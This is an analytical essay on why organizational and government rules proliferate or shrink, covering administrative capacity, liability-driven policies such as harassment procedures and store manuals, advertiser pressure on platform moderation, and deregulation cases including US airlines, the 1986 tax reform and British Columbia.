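The number of environmental rules has grown much faster than governments' capacity to carry them out. Hinterleitner and colleagues report that the average set of environmental policies in 21 rich countries grew fivefold between 1976 and 2020, while administrative capacity stayed roughly constant. *Testing theories of policy growth* found a smaller increase, but the number of measures still nearly tripled.

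This is weaker evidence against Niskanen's theory than it seems, because capacity here does not mean the number of staff. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar measure, which combines ratings of how impartial officials are and whether they get their jobs on merit with data on taxes and statistics and an index of environmental institutions such as ministries. A country could hire twice as many inspectors without changing its score.

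The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 13,078 staff in 1980 and 16,155 in January 2025, according to the *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* from the Environmental Protection Network, an advocacy group. The EPA reported 17,359 for 2011, only about a third more than in 1980. By September 2025 the number had dropped to 12,198. In Ireland, people working in environmental fields told researchers at University College Dublin that policy targets kept growing while staff and specialist skills failed to keep pace.

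Politicians get more credit for new policies than for providing the staff to carry them out, so the staff who enforce rules may want fewer of them. In 2022 local authorities in the German state of Baden-Württemberg wrote in a published letter that their "load limit has been exceeded" and that they could not implement new standards and benefits. *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage* (2024) examined how 16 agencies in five European countries chose between policies when they could not implement them all. It found that the choices depended partly on whether politicians could shift the blame for failures, and partly on whether the agencies could get outside resources and were committed to making up for the overload.

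Knill and his colleagues proposed making ministries bear the cost of implementation and giving local bodies a say in drafting. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues tested the idea on environmental and social policy in 21 countries from 1976 to 2018. Where these links were stronger, the gap between policies and the capacity to implement them was substantially smaller. This could mean fewer policies, more capacity or both, and the researchers say the two effects are hard to separate. But the result fits the German letter better than it fits the theory that everyone who works with rules wants more of them.

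None of this refutes Dunleavy's account, because officials who enjoy drafting can write many rules in a small policy office even when there are too few inspectors to enforce them. Testing his account would require counting the people who write rules separately from those who enforce them.

### Self-interest and selection

Staff who aren't trying to protect their jobs can also produce too many rules, because people hired to look for risks are usually good at finding them.

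Suppose a company asks a reviewer to check 1,000 procedures, 20 of which are dangerous. She spots 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so she flags 18 dangerous procedures and 49 safe ones. If the company writes a rule for each, nearly three-quarters of the new rules will be unnecessary, even though she was honest and fairly accurate. Professionals who stress legal risk could also lead companies to write unnecessary rules.

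The kind of person who takes the job also matters. Someone who cares a lot about clean water has more reason to accept a modest salary at an environmental agency, and will probably see more problems that need a rule. Dolan's survey is some evidence against a simple version of this idea, because the health officials did not want more health spending than the public did. But the officials as a group did want more spending on the environment.

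Staff cuts could strengthen selection for officials with more extreme views. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models what happens when a president takes over policymaking and imposes policies that officials dislike. In the model, moderate officials are the most likely to quit, while some with more extreme views stay in the hope of influencing policy under a later president. More than 4,000 employees left the EPA between January 2025 and January 2026, including a majority of its team leaders, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing*. Those figures don't show whether the people who left were more moderate than those who stayed.

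Changing the rewards could help separate self-interest from selection. Niskanen suggested paying a bureau's top staff less when it spends more to produce the same output. A company could similarly guarantee its compliance staff's jobs and pay them a bonus for each unnecessary rule they remove. If they were keeping rules to protect their jobs, they should then find many to delete. If they sincerely believe the rules prevent harm, they will still object to most deletions, and the company will need a second opinion from people who have to follow the rules. The bonus might also persuade staff to drop rules they were right to keep.

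## Fear of lawsuits inside organizations

Even compliance staff with guaranteed jobs may refuse to delete a rule if they think the company might need it in court. Suppose an employee sues over harassment, and her lawyer asks what the company did to prevent it. A manager who relied on good sense instead of a written policy has no document to show the court, and the jury may not believe his account. Unlike the fear of political blame, this fear doesn't depend on publicity, because an employee can sue over something that no journalist hears about.

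### From a vague law to a written policy

American law on sexual harassment is a well-documented example. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not mention harassment. In 1976 and 1977 federal courts began to treat it as sex discrimination when a supervisor made someone's job depend on accepting his advances. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that a "hostile environment" was also illegal. Lawyers for both sides asked the Court whether a grievance procedure could protect an employer, but it declined to say.

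A grievance procedure sets out who hears an employee's complaint and how to appeal. Personnel managers had run such procedures under union contracts since the 1930s, so they had a model ready. *How to Stop Harassment* (Dobbin and Kelly, 2007) describes how personnel journals recommended grievance procedures for harassment and claimed that they would protect employers in court. One article from 1981 cited a case in which an appeals court had in fact rejected that defense two years earlier.

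Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger counted how often grievance procedures came up as a defense in race and sex discrimination cases of all kinds. Dobbin and Kelly report their figures:

| Period | Cases in which a procedure came up | Courts accepted it at least in part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1979 | 4 | 0 |
| 1980 to the 1986 ruling | 9 | 4 |
| The following six years | 36 | 12 |

By the end of 1993 more than 60% of employers had a harassment procedure, although courts had accepted one as a full or partial defense only 16 times. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could use procedures and training to defend themselves in certain cases. By then 19 out of 20 big employers had a procedure, more than offered the unpaid maternity leave that federal law explicitly required.

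So most employers adopted the policy before it gave them much legal protection, and by adopting it they probably helped create that protection. A court that asks whether an employer took reasonable care will look at what other employers do. Once nearly all of them have a grievance procedure, an employer without one looks careless. That gives it a good legal reason to write one, which the first employers may not have had.

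### Why executives ignored their lawyers

Many lawyers advised against these complaint procedures. Some courts held employers liable for a hostile environment only if they knew about it, and a complaint system would ensure they knew. A formal complaint could also make the next incident foreseeable. In 1987 a federal appeals court faulted the employer Avco for failing to stop harassment by a man who had already been through a formal grievance. An executive at a publishing company similarly rejected harassment training, arguing that employees would realize they were being harassed and sue.

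Dobbin and Kelly used data on 389 employers from 1965 to 1997 to test which advice employers followed. Each time a court ruling or new law seemed to raise the risk of a lawsuit, employers became more likely to do what personnel experts had recommended. Employers who consulted personnel experts were more likely to adopt harassment procedures, and those who consulted lawyers were less likely to.

Dobbin and Kelly think personnel experts won because executives like solutions that run smoothly at a predictable cost. Each profession recommended the kind of work it already did. Personnel experts proposed procedures, which a company could set up and then consider the matter dealt with. Lawyers advised companies to call a lawyer whenever somebody complained, which left executives with an open-ended bill and nothing to show the board.

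An employer who asks a personnel consultant for advice may already like procedures, so these results could overstate how much the advice mattered. That preference doesn't explain the response to new rulings as well. But a famous ruling also changes what employees consider fair, and a company might adopt a procedure to look fair rather than to win in court.

In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (1990) argued that employers gave nonunion staff formal grievance procedures in large part for the sake of appearances, because the civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Large employers, those close to the public sector and those with a specialized personnel department came under more pressure. Such employers are also attractive targets for a lawsuit, so the pattern fits both a concern for appearances and a fear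 of lawsuits.

### An exaggerated threat

Employers may also have feared lawsuits more than they needed to. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, studied the *implied contract* doctrine, which in limited circumstances lets employees sue if their employer fires them without good cause. They estimated the risk from published cases in six states and found a "striking disparity" between it and the risk described in professional journals. In their summary, they hold both the legal and personnel professions responsible, but Dobbin and Kelly, describing the same study, say that the legal journals were more accurate and that the exaggeration was in the personnel journals.

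Published cases are an imperfect measure of risk because they leave out employers who paid to settle. *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, by Autor, Donohue and Schwab, found that the doctrine reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. In a state with two million jobs, that would be 16,000 to 34,000 fewer jobs. The paper found no robust effect from two other doctrines that also protected employees against dismissal. Employers therefore seem to respond to at least some kinds of liability, but the study measured employment, not rules.

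Written policies do not always protect employers. Under the implied contract doctrine, a court may find a promise of job security in an employer's own staff handbook. This risk led to more writing, as personnel journals recommended adding a clause saying that the company could dismiss people at will.

### Managing the organization's own risk

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, describes a broader version of this behavior in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). He distinguishes *primary risk* from *secondary risk*. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that since the mid-1990s organizations of all kinds have devoted more and more of their effort to managing secondary risk.

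The two kinds of risk can call for different rules. Checking a suspicious invoice reduces the chance that the accounts are wrong. A form recording that somebody considered the invoice is mainly useful to the auditor later. Once the form exists, staff also have to worry about looking as if they ignored it, which leaves them less time for invoices. Power thinks many organizations make their procedures cautious to guard against legal risks they have partly imagined.

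Defensive behavior can also create work for other people. Power says that university references for students have become so bland that they tell employers little, so employers pay consultants to investigate applicants. Each professor had a sensible reason to write safer references, and none could fix the problem alone by writing frank ones again.

His evidence is thin. The lecture started from his reading of 20 years of back issues of two accountancy magazines, and he calls his observations impressionistic. He also doubts that liability is the main cause. He expected a change in auditors' liability to reduce defensive habits only slightly, since they had become part of how organizations work. Similarly, after 1980, when federal pressure for equality at work eased, the spread of formal procedures among American employers slowed but did not reverse. If fear of lawsuits were the only reason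 employers kept such rules, they should have dropped some when legal pressure eased.

### When the manual becomes evidence

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Walmart in Indiana and sued. Her lawyers used the store's manual, which prohibited staff from leaving a spill unattended. Former managers disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. The trial judge told the jury that the manual's rules tended to show what Walmart regarded as ordinary care, and the jury's verdict left Walmart owing $420,000.

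In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright*, the Indiana Supreme Court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. Boehm (2002) wrote for the court that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, perhaps to keep its store tidy. Negligence law asks what a reasonably careful person would have done, regardless of what the company believed. The jury could still see the manual, but a broken rule did not in itself prove negligence. Boehm added that this approach encourages companies to follow best practices without turning those practices into legal duties. Indiana Courts (2010) reported a later decision that relied on the same reasoning in a case about a medical emergency at an elementary school. The jury instructions in that case would have let jurors find the school negligent simply for not having formed a first aid team.

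New York gives even stronger protection to organizations that write ambitious rules. The Metropolitan Opera told its ushers to escort people to their seats with flashlights when the lights were low. After an intermission, a man with Parkinson's disease walked back unescorted in the dark, lost his balance and fell onto Estelle Gilson, who fell down four steps. Ciparick (2005), in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, wrote for a 6–1 majority that the flashlight rule went beyond ordinary care, so breaking it could not count as evidence of negligence. The dissenting judge wanted a jury to decide, and noted that the opera had recognized the importance of flashlights in its own policy.

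Other courts have been more favorable to plaintiffs. Plaintiff Magazine's *The admissibility of a defendant's written policies and procedures* quotes a 1954 California decision, which held that an employer's rules may show what care the employer thought necessary and that a jury may consider a violation of those rules when deciding whether someone was negligent.

Lawyers who defend companies warn that specific policies can hurt a company in court. Barrow and Holt (2017), in USLAW's *A Balancing Act*, compare two policies for a shop. One tells the manager to "regularly inspect the floor" and the other to walk the store every three hours. If a customer slips four hours after the last inspection, because the manager was busy or needed lunch, the customer's lawyer can point to a broken rule only under the second policy. Barrow and Holt also advise companies to ask courts for protective orders,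 so that a policy disclosed in one lawsuit doesn't circulate among lawyers preparing others.

Fear of lawsuits can therefore make a manual shorter and vaguer, or keep it out of public view. Staff are worse off as a result. A new manager who reads that a task must be done "regularly" has to guess how often, and may guess wrong.

### Which force wins

Suppose a shop with no inspection schedule loses 40% of the lawsuits that customers bring after falls. With a written schedule, it loses 20% if staff kept to the schedule that day and 70% if they didn't. If q is the share of falls that happen while staff are keeping to the schedule, the shop loses a fraction

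0.2q + 0.7(1 − q)

of its cases. This is below 40% only if q is above 60%. If an average defeat costs $100,000, a shop with a q of 90% saves $15,000 per lawsuit by having the schedule, and one with a q of 50% loses $5,000.

A manager can easily overestimate q. Say that staff keep to the schedule on 80% of days, but that falls are three times as likely on the days when they don't. Then only about 57% of falls happen on days when staff kept to it, and the schedule hurts the shop in court. (It may still be worth having, since this calculation ignores the falls it prevents.)

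Whether the schedule helps depends on how courts treat a breach. If they give a breach no weight, as in *Gilson*, the shop loses 40% of its cases after a breach instead of 70%, and the schedule helps at any level of compliance. Companies in New York should therefore be more willing to write demanding rules than companies in California. This seems easy to test by comparing company manuals, but companies would have to share them, and a national chain probably writes a single manual to suit the state whose law is least favorable to it.

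The same reasoning may explain why employers adopted written policies on harassment, while written policies on wet floors look risky. Since 1998 an employer has been able to get some credit for having a complaints procedure, which it only needs to operate when someone complains. A shop's staff have to follow its inspection schedule several times a day, so they will sometimes break it. An AI model that must follow a published rule in millions of conversations will also break it sometimes, and someone suing its developer could point to those failures.

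Deleting a precise rule also carries risk. If a company stops requiring inspections and a customer slips a year later, the customer could ask why it stopped. Companies that share this worry will hesitate both to write precise rules and to remove them, and the caution about removal may well last longer.

### The comparison with medicine

Doctors practice *defensive medicine* when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that when American states directly limited malpractice liability, for instance by capping damages, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber later compared active-duty soldiers treated at US military hospitals, who could not sue, with their families, who could. They found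 that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

These are good reasons to believe that fear of liability changes what professionals do, and that some of the extra precautions achieve little. But the percentages don't apply to rulebooks. An insurer usually pays for an unnecessary scan, and the hospital may earn a fee. A company gets no fee for a new rule and has to pay its own staff to follow it. An extra scan also carries fairly little legal risk for the doctor, provided that someone reads the result, whereas a written rule can create legal risk for the company for years, because staff may break it.

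Researchers who study doctors also have billing records for millions of patients, but nobody has comparable records of company manuals. Dobbin and Kelly's survey recorded only whether an employer had a procedure, not how long it was or whether it worked. Edelman and her colleagues found that grievance procedures don't reduce harassment complaints to the government. This is evidence against the promise that procedures would stop complaints before they reached court. The procedures may still have reduced harassment, however, if they also made employees more willing to complain.

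State courts adopted the implied contract doctrine in different years, so researchers can estimate its effect on employment. With a large archive of dated staff handbooks, a researcher could use the same timing to test whether the handbooks grew after a court adopted the doctrine, and whether the added text was rules or disclaimers.

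## Advertisers and the rules of online platforms

In the United States, a 1996 law protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so fear of lawsuits can't explain much of Facebook's and YouTube's rules on hate speech and violence. Both platforms get most of their revenue from advertisers, who don't want their ads to appear beside a terrorist's video and can spend their money elsewhere.

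Advertisers have some reason to worry about harmful comments under their ads. *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance* (2026) found that such comments reduce trust in the brand and make the ad less effective, even when they don't mention the brand. The results cast doubt on one participant's view that most people ignore trolls.

A company that buys millions of ad placements can't look at each one. It needs categories that software can check, such as "graphic violence", and somebody has to define them. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compared how several firms that sell such checks rated the same news stories, and found that the firms often disagreed. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to write common standards. GARM's framework defined low,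 medium and high risk for each of 11 topics. Many of these 33 definitions repeat the same phrases, according to *From brand safety to suitability* (Griffin, 2023).

Advertisers' demands can also lead a platform to create a second set of rules. YouTube has one set for what people may post and another for which videos can carry ads. Griffin reports that YouTube withheld ads from videos discussing terrorism or sensitive current events such as war, so a journalist could post a report about a war but earn no advertising money from it. Advertisers can choose among tiers of the remaining videos according to how much risk they will accept, so a third set of definitions applies to those videos.

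### Advertising compared with subscriptions

A platform may want rules even if its advertisers never complain. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) show why in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* by comparing a platform that sells ads with one that charges its users.

In their model, each potential user has a score x between 0 (mild) and 1 (extreme), and posts content with the same score. Scores are spread evenly. Reading is worth v to everyone, but people dislike posts more extreme than their own. Posting is worth αx, so extreme people get the most out of it. The platform removes everything above a cutoff y, and the people who would have posted it leave. For anyone below the cutoff, using the platform is worth

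U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

People join the advertising platform if their net benefit from using it is at least zero, and the subscription platform if that benefit at least covers the fee. The advertising platform earns the same amount from each user, so it tries to attract as many users as possible.

Suppose v is 0.375. The mildest people stay away unless the platform removes roughly the most extreme 13% of posts. The advertising platform removes that share as long as α is below about 0.87, because it gains more mild users than it loses extreme ones. The subscription platform also has to keep its users willing to pay.

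| Value of posting | Advertising platform | Subscription platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (α = 0.2) | Removes the most extreme 13%, and 87% of people join | Removes the most extreme 50%, and 50% of people join |
| Higher (α = 0.6) | Removes the most extreme 13%, and 87% of people join | Removes nothing, and 37% of people join |

When α is 0.6, the subscription platform makes more money by charging the most extreme 37% of people a high fee than by attracting milder people. The advertising platform is therefore more likely to moderate, but the subscription platform is stricter when it does moderate.

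Liu and colleagues checked these results against the policies of 103 social media platforms. Only two did not moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms that relied on advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. The finding about advertising is better evidence, since two platforms are too few to establish a pattern, but neither finding measures how long the policies were.

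Advertisers in this model don't care what users post, so it can't explain a boycott. In *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, Madio and Quinn add advertisers whose reputations suffer when their ads appear among unsafe content. Stricter moderation protects their reputations, but it also shrinks their audience if users enjoy the unsafe content.

Suppose an ad campaign earns a company $100,000, and removing all unsafe content would drive away 5% of the audience. The company would lose $5,000 in sales. If it expects the unsafe content to do $8,000 of damage to its reputation, it will prefer the stricter platform. If it expects only $3,000 of damage, it is better off with the larger audience. A platform whose advertisers all expect the damage to be smaller than the lost sales does best by removing nothing.

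In Madio and Quinn's model, as advertisers become more worried, a platform that finds moderation expensive will eventually moderate less and cut its ad prices instead.

### YouTube in 2017

Early in 2017 *The Times* of London reported that big brands' ads were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. The British government and *The Guardian* suspended their ads, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson soon did the same. Google didn't publish YouTube's revenue at the time, so outsiders couldn't measure the loss. Any damage was short-lived, since YouTube's ad revenue rose 37%, from $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018, according to figures Google released later.

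The boycott mostly changed the rules on earning money. YouTube began automatically checking whether each ad-eligible video was safe for brands, and introduced the tiers that let advertisers choose their level of risk. In June 2017 it published more detailed guidelines on which videos could carry ads. These changes directly addressed the advertisers' complaint, so the boycott probably caused or at least hastened them.

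Another change is harder to attribute to a single cause. In April 2017, YouTube stopped channels from earning ad money until they had 10,000 views because, it said, people had been making money from copies of other creators' videos. This was a real problem, but the threshold also kept ads off small channels that nobody had checked, as advertisers wanted.

Relying on categories that software can check also led to some bad decisions. Griffin describes an independent investigation which found that a video could lose its ads over words such as "gay", while an identical video without those words kept them. Some creators responded by leaving such words out of their tags, which made their videos harder to find. Others put more effort into Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, according to research by Andres and colleagues that Madio and Quinn describe.

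### Facebook in 2020

In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July. More than 1,000 companies joined, including Verizon and Unilever. Facebook's revenue for July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier.

Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, and its 100 largest brought in only 16% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2020. If all 100 had left for one month and nobody had taken their place, Facebook would have lost about 5% of a quarter's revenue.

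Other advertisers took the boycotters' place because Facebook sells ads by auction. Say that a big brand would pay $10 to show an ad to a group of users, and two small shops would pay $9.00 and $8.90. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, Facebook gets $9.00. Without the brand it gets $8.90, a loss of about 1%. A boycott costs the platform more when few others want to reach the same users, or when the small advertisers leave too. But many small shops had no other equally cheap way to find customers, especially during the pandemic.

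Facebook nevertheless changed several rules. On June 26 its head, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a ban on ads that described people of a particular race or immigration status as a threat to others. The timing suggests the boycott mattered, but Zuckerberg had promised to review Facebook's policies on June 5, 12 days before the campaign began. In October Facebook banned Holocaust denial, which the campaign had asked it to act on. Zuckerberg said he had changed his mind because of data on rising antisemitic violence.

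Advertisers most clearly influenced definitions. Griffin reports that soon after the boycott, major platforms agreed to align their definitions of hate speech with the WFA's. GARM had been working toward common standards since 2019, so the boycott may have sped up an agreement that was coming anyway.

Facebook may have cared more about bad publicity than about the lost revenue. Campaign groups such as Color of Change encouraged boycotts to make platforms act against racism. When a company pauses its ads, journalists get a new story about Facebook's failures, even if the company spent very little on those ads. If the publicity was what worked, Facebook's response was partly another case of blame avoidance.

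### X from late 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and planned to relax its rules. GroupM, the world's biggest ad buyer, classified it as high-risk, and luxury brands such as Balenciaga paused their ads or left, according to Madio and Quinn. Apple, Disney and IBM suspended their ads in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post.

This boycott was expensive for Twitter. Advertising had provided about 90% of its revenue, and in July 2023 Musk said that ad revenue had fallen by about half. Twitter had relied much more than Facebook on large brands, so it had fewer small advertisers to replace them.

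Yet X's rules on what people could post became looser. Twitter stopped enforcing its policy against COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022. In April 2023 it deleted a line banning users from deliberately calling transgender people by their former names. It gave advertisers new settings to keep their ads away from posts containing certain words, but not the posting rules they had wanted. Musk wanted looser rules for their own sake and could afford to lose money on them. A company with ordinary shareholders might not have tolerated the losses.

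### Dating the changes

To find out whether a boycott caused a rule change, researchers need to know exactly when the rule's wording changed. The Platform Governance Archive, hosted by a research group in Bremen, collects past and present policies of major platforms and now of generative AI services. One of its datasets tracks the terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policies of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube.

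A rule change soon after an advertiser boycott may be a coincidence. If a platform edits its rules twice a month on average, at random times, there is an 86% chance of at least one edit in the 30 days after any event, including a boycott that had no effect. To attribute the edits to a boycott, a researcher would have to show that the platform made more of them than usual and that they concerned what the advertisers had complained about.

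Reddit, which advertisers did not boycott, also cracked down on hate speech in June 2020. This suggests that the protests affected platforms generally, but Reddit sells ads too and may have feared a boycott of its own. A site funded by subscriptions would be a better comparison. If it tightened its rules in the same months, advertisers were probably not the main cause.

A dataset limited to terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policies would miss most of YouTube's 2017 rule changes, because they were in its rules for ads. It could make the boycott look ineffective even though YouTube had written a good deal of new text for advertisers.

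### Pressure in the other direction

On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would replace fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections. Meta also removed several restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, which Mark Zuckerberg called out of touch with mainstream discourse. Trump and other Republicans had long accused the company of censorship, and many users agreed with them.

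Some of this loosening added text to the rules. Meta kept its general ban on insulting people as mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, but added an exception for such insults when they are based on gender or sexual orientation.

Some advertisers were uneasy. EMARKETER's *Marketers rethink brand safety by focusing on context* (2025) quotes an analyst as saying that brands had known, or at least convinced themselves, that Meta's moderation would prevent the worst placements. But no large boycott followed, and Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 16% higher than a year before.

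By then, acting together had become legally risky for advertisers. X sued the WFA and several advertisers in August 2024, claiming that they had used GARM to organize an illegal boycott. The WFA closed GARM within days. A federal judge dismissed the suit on March 26, 2026, holding that X had not shown the kind of harm competition law covers, even if it had lost revenue or cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). X and the WFA settled in July 2026. Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reports that the WFA promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar.

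X is asking an appeals court to revive its boycott suit against ten advertisers, with the US Justice Department's support, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have asked the court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X simply lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, thinks the judge mixed up two questions. In *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, it argues that lost ad sales are the right kind of injury if the boycott was illegal, but that X must separately show that the boycott harmed competition.

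Regulators have gone further than the courts. In April 2026 the FTC, a US agency that enforces competition law, accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of illegally agreeing on common brand-safety standards, partly through GARM. All three settled, and a court approved the orders. Havas settled in June on similar terms. Omnicom and IPG had been under a similar order since 2025, so the FTC now has orders covering the six biggest agencies.

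The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) covers the firm that called Twitter high-risk in 2022 and now trades as WPP Media. The firm admitted no wrongdoing. For ten years it may not agree with rival agencies to restrict advertising on a publisher because of the publisher's news or political commentary. It also may not use its own lists to steer ads away from publishers because of their political views.

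A client can still ask WPP to avoid certain publishers for political reasons, but WPP may not offer that client's list to anyone else. In *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, Public Knowledge expects the similar terms imposed on Omnicom to leave advertisers with more of the research to do themselves. If 200 clients want to avoid much the same websites, their agency may now need 200 lists instead of one. The orders weaken advertisers' collective influence over platforms' rules, but they could increase the number of rules that advertisers write for themselves.

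## When rule systems shrink

Rule systems sometimes get smaller. The water law that Jennings and colleagues studied lost sections and text over 90 years, and Germany cleared out old statutes in 2006. But much of what governments announce as cutting rules leaves the rules in place. A government can postpone a rule or stop enforcing it instead of repealing it. Either may save a company as much money as repeal for a while, but the next government can apply the rule without passing anything, whereas it would have to pass a repealed rule again.

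### Airlines in 1978

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. In four decades it let no new company join the major airlines. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control, and charged roughly half as much for similar distances.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out controls on routes and fares, and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984. By Olson's logic this should not have happened, because each passenger had little to gain while the airlines and their unions had a lot to lose. *The Politics of Deregulation*, by Derthick and Quirk, tries to explain how the passengers won.

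Part of their answer is that economists agreed almost unanimously that the controls were inefficient. The Hoover Institution traces this argument back to the economist Lucile Keyes in 1949. The argument had little effect for 25 years, but when inflation became urgent in the 1970s, politicians wanted a way to lower prices, and economists had already proposed removing the controls.

Politicians also competed for the credit. In 1975, President Ford proposed a bill and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings. Senator Howard Cannon, who led the subcommittee responsible for aviation, risked losing the issue to Kennedy if he did nothing. According to *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), the bill that the Senate Commerce Committee approved by 11 votes to 2 in October 1977 combined Cannon's and Kennedy's proposals. By then President Carter had put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the CAB. Kahn's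 allies ranged from the American Conservative Union to Common Cause, a liberal campaign group. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas and Political Entrepreneurs* (2012) argues that this range made it hard to dismiss the reform as partisan.

Meanwhile the industry's defense weakened. United, the largest airline, supported the reform. Kahn's CAB also began approving discount fares and new routes before Congress acted. An airline has less reason to fight for an agency that is about to stop keeping its rivals out.

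*What caused airline deregulation* contrasts this account with the theories of Stigler and Peltzman, in which organized interests usually get their way. Peltzman later argued that the airlines had little left to protect. Since they couldn't compete on price, they competed by flying more often with emptier planes, which used up the profits that high fares should have brought. This probably helps to explain why the airlines' defense was weak, but not who acted for the passengers, who were no better organized in 1978 than before.

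Congress has never restored the controls on airline fares and routes that it voted to end in 1978. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the institutions and alliances behind the old policy and gives new groups a reason to defend the new one. After 1978, new airlines entered the market, old ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and several went bankrupt. A company that wanted the old system back had no agency to ask and few allies. Many other rules remained, including the safety rules. The 1978 act also created a subsidy for flights to small towns. Congress meant it to last ten years, but it continued for decades after that.

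### Taxes in 1986

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of personal income tax from 50% to 28% and the main corporate rate from 46% to 34%. To pay for this, it ended or narrowed many exceptions, such as a credit for business investment and the deduction for credit card interest. President Reagan wanted lower rates, while Democrats such as Senator Bill Bradley wanted rich people to stop avoiding tax, and each side had to accept the other's goal to get its own.

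Suppose ten industries each earn $100 million, and each has an exception that leaves $40 million untaxed. A 50% tax on the rest raises $300 million. No industry would give up its exception alone, because its tax would rise by $20 million. But if all ten give theirs up together, a 30% tax raises the same $300 million. Each industry still pays $30 million and can spend less on accountants.

The Senate Finance Committee also spent weeks adding exceptions back into the bill, until its chairman, Bob Packwood, abandoned that draft and offered members a much lower tax rate in exchange for dropping most of the exceptions. The committee approved the new version 20–0.

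The same arithmetic explains why the deal eroded. If one of the ten industries gets its exception back, the rate has to rise to 31.25% to bring in the same revenue. That industry pays $18.75 million instead of $30 million, while each of the others pays $1.25 million more. Every industry therefore has a reason to ask for its exception back, and if they all succeed, the rate returns to 50%.

Congress raised the top rate to 31% in 1990 and 39.6% in 1993, which made exceptions more valuable again. A $100 deduction saved a top-rate taxpayer $28 under the 1986 act and $39.60 after 1993. In 1997 Congress cut the tax on capital gains and added credits for children and college fees. Mehrotra and Bayer describe the 1986 reform as unraveling, but they say later laws did not completely overturn it. For example, the top rate has never gone back to 50%.

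Patashnik's argument fits the contrast with airlines. The tax committees kept all their powers after 1986, and no industry had built its business on having few exceptions in the tax code. A more cynical explanation is that legislators who had cleared away the old exceptions could collect campaign money for restoring them. Both explanations predict the same erosion, so the erosion isn't evidence for one over the other.

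The 1986 act cut back exceptions but did not shorten the text. It ran to almost 900 pages and included hundreds of temporary exceptions for particular companies and projects, which helped win votes.

### British Columbia after 2001

In 2001 a center-right party won 77 of the 79 seats in British Columbia's legislature. It promised to cut the province's regulation by a third in three years, and officials began by counting every requirement. They found 330,812, according to *Testimony on the Benefits of a Deregulatory Agenda* (Jones, 2018).

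By 2014, British Columbia had cut requirements by more than 42%, or over 154,000, according to the provincial government's *B.C. receives A for red tape reduction* (2014). The Mercatus Center's *Lessons from British Columbia’s Successful Red Tape Reduction* reports a 48% reduction over 16 years. The 154,000 is 47% of the first count, so the figures use slightly different starting points, but the cut was very large by any of them.

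Jones (2015), in *Cutting Red Tape in Canada*, credits the cuts to leadership from the top, published counts, limits on regulators and steady pressure from small businesses. She was not neutral, because in 2015 she was an executive of the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, which had lobbied for the cuts and was grading the province on them. Still, small business is an unusual lobby for cutting rules, because its members come from every industry and a shop owner who dislikes paperwork gains little from defending any one rule.

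After meeting its target, the government promised no net increase in requirements, and in 2015 it committed to removing one requirement for each new one through 2019. The cut lasted, but the same party governed for all 16 years. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of whether the cuts would survive a government that disliked them.

Jones acknowledges that a count of requirements only indirectly measures what regulation does for people's lives. The count can also fall when a standard replaces a precise rule. In 2004, for instance, the province replaced its detailed forestry code with a law that focused more on results and less on methods. Such a change lowers the count, but a logging company still has to work out what it may do.

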